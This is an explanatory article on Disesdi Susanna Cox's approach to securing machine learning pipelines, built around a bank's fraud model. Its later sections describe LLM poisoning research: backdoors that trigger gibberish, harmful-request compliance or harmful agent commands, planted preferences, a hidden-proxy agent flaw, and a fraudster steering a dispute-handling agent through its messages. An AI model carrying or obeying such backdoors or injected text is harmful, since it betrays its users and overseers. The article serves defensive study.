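# Disesdi Susanna Cox on MLOps security and securing machine learning pipelines

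## Machine learning pipelines and Cox's work on their security

Disesdi Susanna Cox is an AI architect and security researcher who works on protecting machine learning systems. She argues that an organisation has to secure the whole process of collecting data, training a model, releasing it and monitoring it in use. She thinks this work should begin with threat modelling, a structured analysis of what could go wrong in a system and what to do about it. In GlobalDots' *AI Red Teaming Isn't Enough*, an undated podcast interview, she rejected the common alternative of attacking a finished model and blocking whatever succeeds, because there are too many possible attacks for anyone to search. She also publishes as Disesdi Shoshana Cox. *250 Seconds To Breach* (2025), an issue of her newsletter, has Shoshana in the byline and Susanna in the copyright line.

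Cox wants to protect the pipeline, the sequence of mostly automated steps that turns raw data into a trained and deployed model. It needs protection that ordinary software does not, because a model learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules written by programmers. An attacker can therefore change how the model behaves by altering the examples, without changing any code.

### The pipeline of a fraud detection model

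MLOps, short for machine learning operations, is the set of practices and tools engineers use to build, release, monitor and retrain models in regular use. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide mainly about predictive systems, describes it as a way to unite their development and day-to-day operation, with automation and monitoring at every step. *Landseer* (2026), a study of machine learning defences, divides the work into data processing, training, testing and deployment. The learning code is a small fraction of the whole system. The other parts gather and check data, manage computing resources, serve predictions and keep records.

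A bank might use a model to detect fraudulent card payments. The model receives details of each payment, such as the amount, merchant, place and time, and returns a score. If the score is above a threshold, the bank blocks the payment or asks the customer to confirm it. Fraudsters change their methods, so the bank retrains the model every week.

Each weekly run starts with data collection. The pipeline pulls recent payments from the bank's records, along with labels marking which ones turned out to be fraudulent. Many of the labels come from customers disputing charges. The bank may also buy outside data, such as a list of risky merchants. The system's supply chain consists of the data, models, software and services that come from outside the bank.

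The pipeline then cleans the payment data by removing duplicates and handling missing values, converts it into a form the training program can use, and sets some of it aside for testing. Google Cloud recommends an automatic check before training begins. If the data has the wrong form, such as a missing column or an unexpected value, the pipeline should stop so that people can investigate. If the form is right but the statistical pattern has changed, Google Cloud treats the change as a reason to retrain the model.

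That advice makes sense when customers have changed their habits, but it is riskier when someone has changed the data on purpose. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *SecMLOps*, a framework for security across the life of a model, that attackers can exploit drift, the change in data over time, by shifting the data slowly and deliberately. They therefore recommend checking for malicious data before any retraining triggered by a drift alarm.

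In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores fit the labelled payments. Data scientists may try several algorithms and settings and keep the version that performs best. The pipeline then runs the new model on the payments set aside earlier and counts how many frauds it catches and how many honest customers it would block. Google Cloud advises teams to release a new model only if it beats the one in service, and to compare results across segments of the data, since a good average can hide poor results in one region. This test is limited as a security check because it measures how well the model predicts the bank's own records, and any false labels in those records distort the test as well as the training.

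Training produces a model artifact, a stored file that holds the model's weights and can be passed to later steps or other users. The bank keeps it in a registry with the earlier versions. The pipeline should also record which code and settings produced the file, who or what started the run, where the prepared data is stored and which model came before. Google Cloud recommends these records for debugging and for returning to an older version. Zhang and colleagues value them as evidence because they give data and models a provenance, a history of where they came from and what people did to them, that investigators can trace after an incident.

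In deployment, the bank adds the artifact to the service that scores live payments, often for a small share of the traffic at first. It then monitors the model until the next one replaces it. The bank cannot measure accuracy immediately, because some customers notice a fraud only weeks later, so it also watches indirect signs such as the share of payments that the model flags. Cox wants the limits for such signs set in advance. In an example with made-up numbers that she gave GlobalDots, if the ratio of red dots to blue dots passing through a system rises by 27 per cent, the operators know that something is wrong and can call in a human reviewer.

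Pipelines vary in how much they automate. At the lowest level of maturity in Google Cloud's scheme, data scientists carry out every step by hand, pass the finished model to the engineers, and release a new version only a couple of times a year. At that pace, somebody can look closely at each release. But the bank produces about fifty-two models a year, and a bad record that arrives on Monday may affect the following week's decisions, so any inspection the bank wants has to be part of the pipeline.

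### The comparison with DevOps

MLOps grew out of DevOps, the practice of joining software development and operations. Zhang and colleagues trace DevOps to Patrick Debois and the Agile Conference of 2008. At the time, developers wanted frequent updates, while the operators who kept systems running wanted stability, and keeping the two groups separate caused conflict and delay. DevOps had them work together and automate many tasks. Continuous integration automatically tests every code change, and continuous delivery makes software that passes ready for release without a long manual handover.

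Machine learning teams kept both ideas but had to extend them. Google Cloud notes that integration tests now have to cover data and models as well as code, and that teams deliver a training pipeline that then deploys prediction services. Continuous training, the automatic retraining of a model in service, has no counterpart in ordinary software. A model can also get worse without being changed, because the conditions its data describes have changed.

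For security, the important difference is that a code review establishes less about a machine learning pipeline than about an ordinary program. If the bank's programmers have changed nothing since last week, an ordinary program rebuilt from the same code and components should behave as before, and last week's review still holds. The fraud pipeline, however, produces a different model when it runs on a new week's payments. Even if a reviewer finds every line of the training code correct, the model could let through one merchant's fraudulent charges because somebody had marked similar charges as honest. Reading the model would seldom help, since it consists largely of numbers fitted to data. Code review is still necessary, but it cannot show that the system is sound.

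The working environment differs too. A programmer can build much of a bank's ordinary software with invented accounts, but a data scientist needs real payments to train on. OWASP AI Exchange's *3. Development-time threats* points out that this work typically happens outside the regular setting for application development, which adds to the attack surface, the set of places where an attacker can get at a system. A newer version of the page also warns that a malicious component used during development, such as a data-processing library or even the training framework, could reach the training data or the model's parameters.

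DevSecOps, an extension of DevOps, builds security checks into software development. MLSecOps builds security measures specific to machine learning into the MLOps pipeline. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, DevSecOps focuses on code and infrastructure, and MLSecOps extends that protection to data and models.

### Four attacks on the bank's model

In data poisoning, an attacker changes or adds training records so that the model misbehaves, for example by getting fraudulent payments labelled as legitimate. An attacker can also tamper with the model artifact, altering or replacing the stored file so that the bank deploys a model it did not train. In model theft, an attacker copies the model, either by taking the file or by querying the live service many times and building an imitation from its answers. In an evasion attack, a fraudster shapes a payment, perhaps by adjusting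 its amount or timing, so that the deployed model mistakes it for a legitimate one.

These attacks require different kinds of access. Anyone with a card can attempt evasion. Poisoning may not require a break-in either, since customers supply part of the training data whenever they pay or dispute a charge. Replacing the artifact requires permission to write to the registry. A model can be stolen in several ways, so the OWASP AI Exchange, which sorts threats by where the attack takes place, lists theft more than once. A thief may read the parameters from a file on the live system or find them in a data scientist's version control system. OWASP AI Exchange's *2. Input threats* also covers extraction through use of the deployed model, which a bank cannot prevent by restricting access to the file.

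Zhang and colleagues place poisoning in the planning phase, when a team chooses its first datasets, and again at retraining. For the bank, weekly retraining is the larger worry. It has time to examine the original dataset, but new records arrive every week and go into a model almost immediately.

There is practical evidence that intruders can reach these targets. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, describes research from 2024 by Hawkins and Thompson of IBM's X-Force security team on three widely used platforms: Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Google Cloud Vertex AI. An attacker with valid credentials could poison training data on them, steal models and data, and exploit production pipelines. Because the attacker needs valid credentials, much of the defence is ordinary account security, but machine learning adds to the damage that one stolen login can do.

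### The scale of the problem

*Security Risks and Best Practices of MLOps*, a review by Calefato, Lanubile and Quaranta (2024), shows how broad the subject is and how little has been written about it. They searched Google Scholar for academic papers and Google for technical articles, found 60 promising results, and kept the 13 that gave usable advice on securing a pipeline. From these they drew 15 risks and 27 recommended practices, which they grouped under eight themes, including access control, network security, the supply chain and staff training.

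Twelve of the 13 sources were blog posts and similar material without peer review. The only academic source was a 2022 paper by Zhang and Jaskolka, and a search through citations turned up no others. Calefato and colleagues found no accepted definition of MLOps security and concluded that knowledge of the subject was at an early stage. The figures 15 and 27 therefore count what a small group of writers mentioned. They do not measure how often attacks occur or how well any of the practices works.

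Support for individual items is uneven. Six of the sources named data poisoning as a risk, and nine recommended monitoring the behaviour of models and pipelines. Only one recommended keeping provenance records for data, and only one recommended encrypting and signing models against tampering, though both measures would protect the bank where a code review does not help. Many of the risks were familiar, such as malicious insiders and unauthorised access, and established security practice already addresses them. Calefato and colleagues found the risks specific to machine learning mostly in the handling of data and models, which is also the basis of Cox's case for protecting the pipeline.

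In more detailed later work, Zhang and colleagues assign security duties to eight roles, from business stakeholder to dedicated security engineer, and apply their framework to a pedestrian detection system. But in *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, Evans and Shorov (2025) saw security practice lagging behind the rush to deploy AI.

### Cox's professional work

Cox told GlobalDots that she started out as a red teamer, testing systems by acting as their attacker, and then turned to AI. She said that she was studying how AI systems break by about 2010, and that she received a patent in 2024 for a defensive design in federated AI, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data. Her speaker biography for OWASP's 2024 conference in San Francisco describes a career in mission-critical AI for aerospace and defence, including posts as red team lead, data scientist and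 chief data officer. Infosecurity Magazine's biography says she has more than a decade of experience in mission-critical AI and has trained executives, security teams and investors in AI security and threat modelling. Speakers commonly supply such biographies themselves, so they are better evidence of how Cox presents her career than of its details.

Cox has contributed to the OWASP AI Exchange, an open project that collects threats to AI systems and defences against them. It is run by OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. The project's contributor list names 83 people from 25 countries and credits Cox with "Federated learning, testing, and much more". SANS, a security training organisation, describes her in its biography as a member of the core author team and the project's AI policy lead. According to the Exchange's *0. AI Security Overview*, the project has contributed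 50 pages to standards for the EU AI Act and 70 to ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security. These totals cover the whole project and don't show which passages Cox wrote.

Cox also writes a newsletter, *Angles of Attack*, for a wider audience of executives and technology and policy professionals. It has over 2,000 subscribers, according to its page. The twentieth edition came out in October 2025 and the fifty-first in May 2026, a rate of about one a week. In the fifty-first edition, *AI Red Teaming Has A Subspace Solution* (2026), she announced a course in AI threat modelling with the training firm Shostack + Associates.

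Cox has written fewer technical papers. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025), written with Niklas Bunzel of the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology, covers attacks that carry over from one model to another. Her 2022 paper proposed a security architecture for the pipeline, and The MLSecOps Podcast discussed it in *A Closer Look at "Securing AIML Systems in the Age of Information Warfare"*. Her SANS biography describes it as the first paper on MLSecOps, though it is not among the 13 sources that Calefato and colleagues selected.

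## The 2022 security architecture and the threat modelling talks

In April 2022 Cox published her design for a secure pipeline, *Securing AIML Systems in the Age of Information Warfare*, on Zenodo, an open research repository (Cox, 2022). (AIML is her shorthand for AI and machine learning.) She proposed an architecture that covers everyday security, auditing, and the detection of data threats and information warfare. She also modelled the contest between attacker and defender, and adapted a threat model and a set of resilience measures to the usual MLOps cycle.

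Information warfare is the attempt to gain an advantage by corrupting or controlling the information an opponent relies on. Cox cites research on Russian trolls on Twitter alongside research on poisoned training data, and the two subjects overlap in any system that learns from its users. If thousands of fake accounts share a propaganda story, they spread it themselves and also alter the training data of a recommendation model, which may learn that the story is popular and show it to more people.

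The bank's fraud model has a similar weakness. Checking individual records could catch a data threat such as a batch of labels that contradict the card records. A coordinated campaign is harder to detect. If two hundred customers with no obvious connection all confirmed the same merchant's charges as honest, each confirmation would look normal by itself, and the bank would have to compare customers with one another to find the campaign.

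### What an attacker needs

Cox calls her method boolean path threat modelling. A boolean value is either true or false. In a November 2024 talk, she summarised the top level of the model as four conditions that must all be true for the attacker, Red, to succeed: Red gets access to the system, knows enough to attack it, has the resources and ability to carry the attack out, and damages the defender's mission. The defender, Blue, can stop the attack by making any one of these conditions false.

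A gang that wants the bank to approve its charges can get access with ordinary cards, since its payments become training data. It can learn about the model by making small payments and seeing which go through. It also needs enough accounts to shift the pattern in the data. For the attack to work, the next model has to approve the payments the gang cares about.

Cox lists intake from users, feedback loops, the supply chain and a security breach as routes to training data. The bank cannot shut out its own customers, so it would do better to work on the other conditions. If the bank capped the number of training records from any group of linked accounts, the gang would need far more accounts. A good enough test before release would keep the damaged model out of service.

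True-or-false conditions make this reasoning easy to follow, but they hide differences of degree. Fifty accounts may be too few to affect the model, while five thousand may be plenty. The bank would have to experiment on its own model to find out how many accounts it takes to affect it.

Cox describes the contest over time using the OODA loop, a model of decision-making from military tactics. Each side observes, orients itself by making sense of what it has seen, decides and acts, and the side that completes the loop faster has the advantage. Cox argues that AI speeds up Red's loop because Red can use it to gather and filter information, and because access to Blue's data and feedback loops lets Red see quickly what works.

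The bank is at a disadvantage in such a contest because a fraudster learns within seconds whether a payment has gone through, while the bank may wait weeks for a customer to complain. If the fraudster tries one payment an hour, he sees 168 results before the bank trains its next model. The indirect signs that the bank monitors would help because they can change within hours. The bank can use the loop to find where it is slow, but not to estimate how likely an attack is.

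### Resilience and an older reliability method

Cox told her 2024 audiences that nobody can prevent every incident, so the goal should be resilience, and she said that controls should, among other things, help return a system to a trusted state. The bank could usefully measure how long bad records go undetected after they arrive, and how long it then takes to put the last sound model back into service. The recovery time depends on the records described earlier, because the bank cannot tell which model to restore without knowing which ones learned from the bad data.

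Her 2022 reference list includes five works on failure mode and effects analysis, a method from reliability engineering. The oldest, from 1979, is about software. Engineers using the method list the ways each part of a system could fail. They rate each failure for how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, commonly on scales from 1 to 10, and multiply the ratings to decide what to fix first.

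Suppose the bank's engineers rate the risk of false "honest" labels entering the weekly data at 8 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 9 for difficulty of detection, which gives 8 × 4 × 9 = 288. Adding a check that compares new labels with the original dispute records might lower the detection rating to 3 and the total to 96. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Cox.

The method suits parts that wear out or break by accident. An attacker chooses which failure to cause, and may well choose one that the engineers rated as rare because nobody had tried it yet. The occurrence rating is therefore the least reliable number in the calculation against an attacker. Cox asks what Red would need, which gives the engineers a better basis for that rating than past frequency.

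### The questions in the 2024 talks

Cox (2024) presented *Threat Modeling in the Age of AI* at an OWASP conference in San Francisco. She began with four questions from the *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, a statement of principles for the practice: what is the team working on, how could it fail, how will the team respond, and was that response good enough? She wanted teams to write down their answers and apply the method consistently. Also drawing on the manifesto, she warned them against relying on one gifted expert or waiting for a perfect diagram.

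Her main point about AI was that data, the "new oil" of 2012, had become the new attack vector, the route by which an attack arrives. The dates are rhetorical, since her own 2022 paper cites 2017 work by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang on defences against data poisoning. But the change of emphasis matters to security teams whose members have spent their careers examining code and networks.

Cox then gave three questions for a team to ask about its AI system. She meant one of them, "Is it secure?", to get developers and data scientists thinking about security, and she asked whether they really knew all their dependencies. The bank would have to list the purchased file of risky merchants and the libraries that process its data, as well as the software it wrote itself.

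The question "Can we operationalize?" is about whether the protection can run as part of daily work. In Cox's view, a team with no plan for monitoring its systems, outputs and data very likely has security problems. An analyst at the bank who checks the labels by hand whenever she has time is useful, but training jobs will run whether or not she has checked them. The bank needs a check that runs before every training job, and somebody with the authority to stop the job when the check fails.

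The last question, "Does it scale?", can rule out a control that works well in a trial. Suppose the bank handles two million payments a week and sends one per cent of them, or 20,000, to human reviewers. If each reviewer can handle 1,000 a week, the bank needs 20 reviewers, and 40 if the number of payments doubles. It may decide to hire the extra 20. If it doesn't, the original reviewers will either fall behind or spend half as long on each case.

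Cox told teams to map the attack surface by learning their data flows, provenance and governance. To trace its data flows, the bank might follow one disputed charge from the customer's phone call to the call centre's database, then to the table of labels and into the training set. It may also find a copy on a data scientist's laptop, made for an experiment. Cox pointed out that such experiments use and produce valuable data, often without the safeguards of the main system.

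Provenance is the bank's record of who entered each label, when, and on what evidence. If a call centre worker turns out to have taken bribes, investigators can find every label that worker entered and every model trained on them. Governance is the set of rules about who may collect, change and use the data. Under a sensible rule, the worker who records a dispute could not also approve the label for training, so a bribed worker would need an accomplice to commit the fraud.

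Cox called threat modelling the original purple team technique, because it makes defenders think like attackers. At the bank, a fraud investigator could propose ways to cheat the model, and the engineers who run it could say what they would notice. Finding gaps this way takes little effort, and a team can do it before building anything. These discussions cannot replace an exercise in which the investigator submits false disputes to a test copy of the pipeline, because the engineers may be wrong about what their alarms would catch.

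### Three ways to sort the threats

In the November talk, Cox compared her own model with two other approaches. One was a taxonomy from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which starts from the attacker's goals and adapts the traditional security goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability. An availability attack degrades the model's performance indiscriminately, an integrity attack makes the model give wrong predictions, and a privacy attack extracts information about the training data or the model.

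The other was the OWASP AI Exchange, which divides threats into three groups. Threats through use reach the model through its ordinary inputs, as when a fraudster disguises a payment. Development-time threats affect the data, the model or the tools while the team is building the system. Runtime application security threats affect the live software around the model, such as the server that stores its weights.

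The same false labels get a different description under each approach:

| Approach | Sorts threats by | False "honest" labels in the bank's data | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | The attacker's goal | An integrity attack if they protect certain charges, an availability attack if they ruin the model generally | Which harm to measure |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Where and when the attack happens | A development-time threat | Where to put a control |
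| Cox's boolean path model | What the attacker needs | Access through disputes, knowledge from test payments, enough accounts, and a harmful result | Which condition to break |

The approaches work well together. A bank that used only NIST's categories would know that its model's integrity was at risk, but not whether to guard the call centre or the payment service. The Exchange would point it to the data used in development. Cox's model adds the gang's costs, which neither of the other classifications puts first, but it takes more work because the bank has to trace the conditions for each attack separately. The Exchange is probably the easiest of the three for a team starting out, and Cox herself told her San Francisco audience to use it when mapping their attack surface.

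### Two claims about MLSecOps

In San Francisco Cox said that production-grade AI at scale is "impossible" without MLSecOps. Taken literally, this is false, because companies evidently can run AI at scale without adequate security, at least until something goes wrong. Cox (2025) herself complained in August 2025, in *60,000 Ways To Get AI Agents Wrong*, that companies were rapidly deploying AI agents while security lagged behind.

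The claim would be true by definition if Cox replied that an insecure system is not "production-grade", and a bank could not learn from it what happens if it skips the work. A claim that pipelines without MLSecOps have more frequent or more expensive failures would be worth testing, but that would require comparing similar organisations that had and had not adopted the practices. The recommendations that Calefato and colleagues counted do not provide that comparison.

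Other advocates have been more careful. The Cloud Security Alliance calls traditional security insufficient for machine learning because of threats such as data poisoning. Evans and Shorov argue that an MLOps process that ignores security runs the same risks as DevOps without DevSecOps. Both positions give the bank a reason to act, and many companies' inaction does not refute either of them.

Whether Cox's 2022 paper was the first on MLSecOps is harder to settle. Her biography on the SANS *SEC595* course page describes it as the first and as still the state of the art in defensive AI architecture. She told GlobalDots in an interview that it was the first such paper and contained the first architecture for putting these defences into practice. The interview and the biography count as one piece of evidence, because both probably rest on her own account.

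Cox was using the term MLSecOps by April 2022, the date of the paper. She was early and plausibly the first, but the date doesn't rule out earlier uses. The only academic source that Calefato and colleagues selected, by Zhang and Jaskolka, also dates from 2022, so the order may depend on the month of publication and on what counts as a paper on MLSecOps. Some of the ideas were certainly older. Cox cites Kalin, Noever and Ciolino, who in 2021 proposed organising machine learning developers into colour-coded teams, a practice familiar from security.

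"State of the art" is a claim about performance. To support it, engineers would need to build her architecture and a rival one, attack both in the same way, and compare their detections, false alarms and cost. SANS cites no such comparison. The MLSecOps Podcast, presented by Protect AI, a security vendor with its own machine learning tools, devoted an episode to the paper. The episode is a sign of industry interest, but it did not test the design.

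### The OpenSSF guide

In August 2025, three years after Cox's paper, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a guide by Evans and Shorov that covers much of the same material. Evans and Shorov divide the pipeline into nine stages, from planning to monitoring, and put threat modelling in the first. Like Cox, they want security in every step and want data scientists, engineers and security staff to share responsibility for it.

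They are more specific about who does what. Cox's San Francisco slides list developers, DevOps staff, data scientists and machine learning engineers as the people who must work together. Evans and Shorov assign roles to each of the nine stages and include a security practitioner in every one. At the bank, that practitioner would work with a data engineer on the incoming payments and with a machine learning engineer on retraining.

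They also match ten threats from another OWASP list to the stages. Data poisoning appears in planning, where they count every threat as relevant, and in data engineering, pipeline development, continuous training and monitoring. Supply chain attacks appear in every stage except monitoring. A bank could use this table as a checklist, which is quicker than using Cox's questions to work out the threats for itself, but the checklist could miss a threat specific to the bank, such as the bribed call centre worker.

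Evans and Shorov extend tools that already protect open-source software, including Sigstore, which developers use to sign files so that others can detect tampering. Signing would help the bank detect a replaced model artifact. It would not help if a customer supplied a false label through the proper channel, because the bank would sign the model trained on that label. Cox's interest in feedback loops and coordinated deception is more directly relevant to that problem.

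Cox also wants data scientists to think about security themselves, while Evans and Shorov imagine one who wants tools with protection built in, so that he need not become a security expert. They cite a 2024 survey to support their view that people in such jobs know much less about security on average than traditional software developers do. Good tools are probably the more dependable way to prevent routine mistakes, but threat modelling still needs the data scientist, who may be the only participant who knows how a few hundred strange labels would change the model.

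The overlap between Cox's work and OpenSSF's guidance suggests that her general approach has become ordinary advice. It is weaker evidence that the approach works, because Evans and Shorov did not set out to test her architecture when they wrote the guidance.

### From pipelines to agents

Cox has since applied the method to AI agents, systems in which a model plans a task and carries it out over several steps, often with access to other software. In her July 2025 Hamburg talk, *Threat Modeling AI*, Cox (2025) kept the four questions and the three steps for mapping the attack surface. She gave more time to the first question, "What are we working on?", because agents have different parts from a predictive model. The fraud pipeline has registries, monitoring and an approval step before release. A single agent may have a memory and a way of breaking a goal into smaller ones, and a group of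 agents may have another agent to coordinate them.

She also moved the questions "Is it secure?", "Can we operationalize?" and "Does it scale?" to the end of the process as a way to measure success, but they work better at the beginning. "Is it secure?" is a good way to start a discussion, but two teams could give opposite answers about the same system unless they had first agreed on what counts as secure. In Hamburg she also called for threat modelling at every stage of development, whereas Evans and Shorov place it in planning. Her advice is better for a system that changes as often as the fraud model.

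In the August newsletter Cox argued that an agent's architecture determines its attack surface. She quoted OWASP's generative AI project, which had written in a guide released days earlier that the choice of architecture "significantly influences" the attack surface. OWASP's weaker claim is easier to defend, since two agents with the same architecture can carry very different risks if only one has permission to move money. Cox then published articles on the components of agents, covering control flow and planning in August and memory in October.

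She took one example from the security company Noma, which had found a flaw it called AgentSmith in LangChain Hub, a site where developers share prompts and agents. An attacker could upload an agent with hidden proxy settings. When someone tried the agent, everything they sent passed through the attacker's server, including the key to their OpenAI account. The flaw has since been fixed. Cox pointed out that the conversations could be worth more than the key, for instance if they contained health records. Her advice about provenance also applies here, in that a company should know who made an agent before sending it anything confidential.

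OWASP published a list of the ten main security risks for agents in December 2025, according to Galileo's *OWASP ASI01*. Cox had just written about what she called "Agentic Ops", and she began a series that worked through the list using threat modelling, secure operations and design for test. Design for test, as she described it to GlobalDots, means engineers build a system so that they can test it, and use the threat model to decide what to test. By 1 June 2026 she had reached the fourth risk, the agent's supply chain, in *Attacking & Threat Modeling The Agentic Top Ten* (Cox, 2026).

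The bank might use an agent to handle disputes by reading customers' messages, looking up the payments and labelling them. A fraudster could write a message to persuade the agent that a charge was honest, and that label would go into the next week's training data. If the agent kept a memory of past cases, the same message might also affect how it treated other customers. Cox's three steps would help the bank find this route, because anyone who followed the data from the message to the training set would see that a stranger's words could now change the fraud model.

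Cox told GlobalDots that agents also need monitoring limits set in advance, but this advice is harder to apply to an agent than to the fraud model. The fraud model produces one score per payment, so the bank can quickly learn what a normal day looks like. An agent may handle two similar disputes through different but reasonable sequences of steps. The bank could still set firm limits on particular actions, such as the number of labels the agent may change in an hour, but a patient fraudster who needed only a few labels changed could stay below them.

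## Poisoned training data and untrusted models

In October 2025, researchers from the AI company Anthropic and two British institutes reported that 250 documents were enough to poison a large language model. On 12 October, in *250 Seconds To Breach*, Cox wrote that the result confirmed that AI's attack surface is "effectively infinite" and easy to hit.

The researchers had planted a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger. The bank's fraud model could acquire one through its weekly labels. If a gang makes hundreds of payments of exactly 41.17 and confirms each one as honest, the model may learn that this amount signals an honest payment. The gang could then spend 41.17 at a time on stolen cards, while the model scores every other payment as before. The bank's pre-release test would probably miss the problem, because the few test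 payments for that amount would come mostly from the gang and carry the same "honest" labels.

### Cox's argument

Cox thinks an attacker could use AI to write 250 poisoned documents in seconds, and that fewer might be enough against some targets. She says she has done calculations for more damaging versions of the attack, but she does not include those calculations in her argument.

She then compares attacks on AI with social engineering, such as talking an employee into giving up a password. Language offers so many ways to trick people that no training course can cover them all. Cox sees the same problem in models that take instructions in ordinary language. These models receive both instructions and data through the prompt and cannot fully separate them. She considers people easier to defend, because they learn and understand context. She thinks that poisoning, evasion and malicious prompts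 all exploit the same mathematical facts about AI, and that the attack surface cannot be fully defended.

In the same issue, she warns business leaders about five pitfalls in buying predictive AI. She urges them to question vendors closely to tell engineering from marketing, because she believes the market has an incentive to keep buyers uninformed.

### The 250-document experiment

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. Earlier researchers had assumed a fixed share, such as 0.1 per cent. On that assumption, larger models would be safer, because developers train them on more data and an attacker would have to plant more poisoned documents.

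The team trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of data. They ran each set-up three times, which produced 72 models.

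Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. To test this, the researchers gave the models 300 clean passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of the output. An increase of more than 50 indicated clearly damaged text. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

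The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. Their share of the largest model's training data was:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent

That is about one token in 620,000. The same documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens, a share about 22 times as large. The attack worked no better on that model, so the number of documents mattered far more than their share.

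Cox complained that Anthropic had tested, or at least published, only the narrow case of gibberish, but the paper covers two other backdoors. One made a model switch from English to German. The other made a finished chat model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. There too, the outcome depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Cox is partly right, though, because the figure of 250 comes from the gibberish test alone. Her remark that fewer might do also has some support, since Souly and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which Wan and others needed only 100 poisoned examples at a later stage of training.

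The researchers did not know whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. They also had not tested whether a backdoor planted early would survive the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean text, its backdoor slowly weakened.

### Getting documents into the training set

Cox's 250 seconds cover only writing the documents, which is the easy part. The breach also depends on a developer collecting the documents and keeping them. In its own account of the study, Anthropic argues that attackers are limited mainly by access to the training data. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make that page longer. Anthropic also considers poisoning somewhat favourable to defenders, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text before the defender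 inspects the data and the model.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers assume attackers have too much access. In its survey of 271 people working with AI in industry, 71.6 per cent said outsiders could not access their training data, and only 6.6 per cent said it was publicly accessible. Yet in 13 of 16 academic papers on poisoning, the attacker altered between 10 and 30 per cent of the data, and in the other three the attacker altered more.

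The later result on 250 documents weakens this objection for language models, since an attacker may need to poison only a tiny share of the training data. The survey also found indirect routes for an attack. Roughly four in ten of the respondents with closed training data took some of it from public sources, and 48.1 per cent of all respondents fine-tuned models made by others, which means training them further on their own data. A bank that added its customers' disputes to its training data every week could still have truthfully answered that outsiders had no access to that data.

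For the public web, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds. They considered an attacker who posts comments automatically on other people's websites. In a sample of 181,857 pages, 3.4 per cent had comment sections. In simulations, 71.9 per cent of planted comments survived the conversion of pages into plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those got through the filters that developers use to remove poor material. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

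0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training set would have to try about 190,000. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider this feasible with automated posting. They may overestimate the attacker's chances, because they posted nothing on live sites, where spam protection might have blocked many comments. They also take the threshold of 250 from an experiment with much longer documents. Their comments averaged 37.5 words, and nobody knows whether 250 comments that short would have the same effect.

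Cox's phrase "effectively infinite" fairly describes the number of different poisoned texts an attacker could write. But an attacker has fewer ways into a training set, and a defender can often list them. At the bank they include customers' disputes, the purchased list of risky merchants, staff with access to the labels, and stolen logins. A cap on records from linked accounts works against any kind of false label, including kinds nobody has thought of. Cox's 2022 method relies on this kind of reasoning, since the defender stops an attack by removing one of the conditions it needs. A developer who trains on billions of web pages is closer to the situation she describes, because no one can vet that many authors.

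### Backdoors after later training

Two experiments from 2026 address what the 250-document study left open, and they point in different directions.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned the first stage of training and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent issue a harmful command when its input contained a trigger. When the trigger was ordinary text that could occur in a user's request, the largest model (4 billion parameters) issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of prompts, compared with 13.1 per cent for the smallest (0.6 billion). The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on normal tasks, so ordinary ability tests would not have exposed them.

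That attack used about 500,000 documents, or 0.1 per cent of the training data. The researchers also tried 2,500 documents with a different trigger, a rare string that the attacker has to put in front of the agent. That was ten times as many documents as in the gibberish experiment, but about the same amount of text. In a single training run, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4 per cent of prompts, so 250 documents is not a general threshold for serious attacks. Even that rate could be useful to an attacker, however, if thousands of people used the agent every day.

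Graf and colleagues instead planted a preference, using text that praised one company over a rival. The poisoned text made their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favour that company 19 percentage points more often. Further training on clean conversations reduced this increase to 2.6 points. In the smallest model, 7.4 of the original 18.6 points remained.

Larger models were more vulnerable after clean training in one experiment but recovered better in the other, perhaps because the attackers planted different things. Clean conversations may dilute a general preference, but a rare trigger never comes up in them, so the model has no chance to unlearn the response. Neither team tested models close to the size of the leading commercial ones, so a developer cannot count on later training to remove poison.

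### Development-time threats in the OWASP AI Exchange

OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats* covers data poisoning and two other ways to corrupt a model before deployment. An attacker can tamper with the stored model, for instance by hiding malware in it that runs when someone loads the file, or manipulate a model at its supplier before the buyer receives it.

The bank's options depend on where the attack happens. The bank can restrict access to its own label table and model registry, but it cannot guard a supplier's computers. For a purchased model, it has to rely on choosing the supplier carefully and on checks after delivery. The Exchange also counts outside hosting services and the tools that agents use as part of the supply chain.

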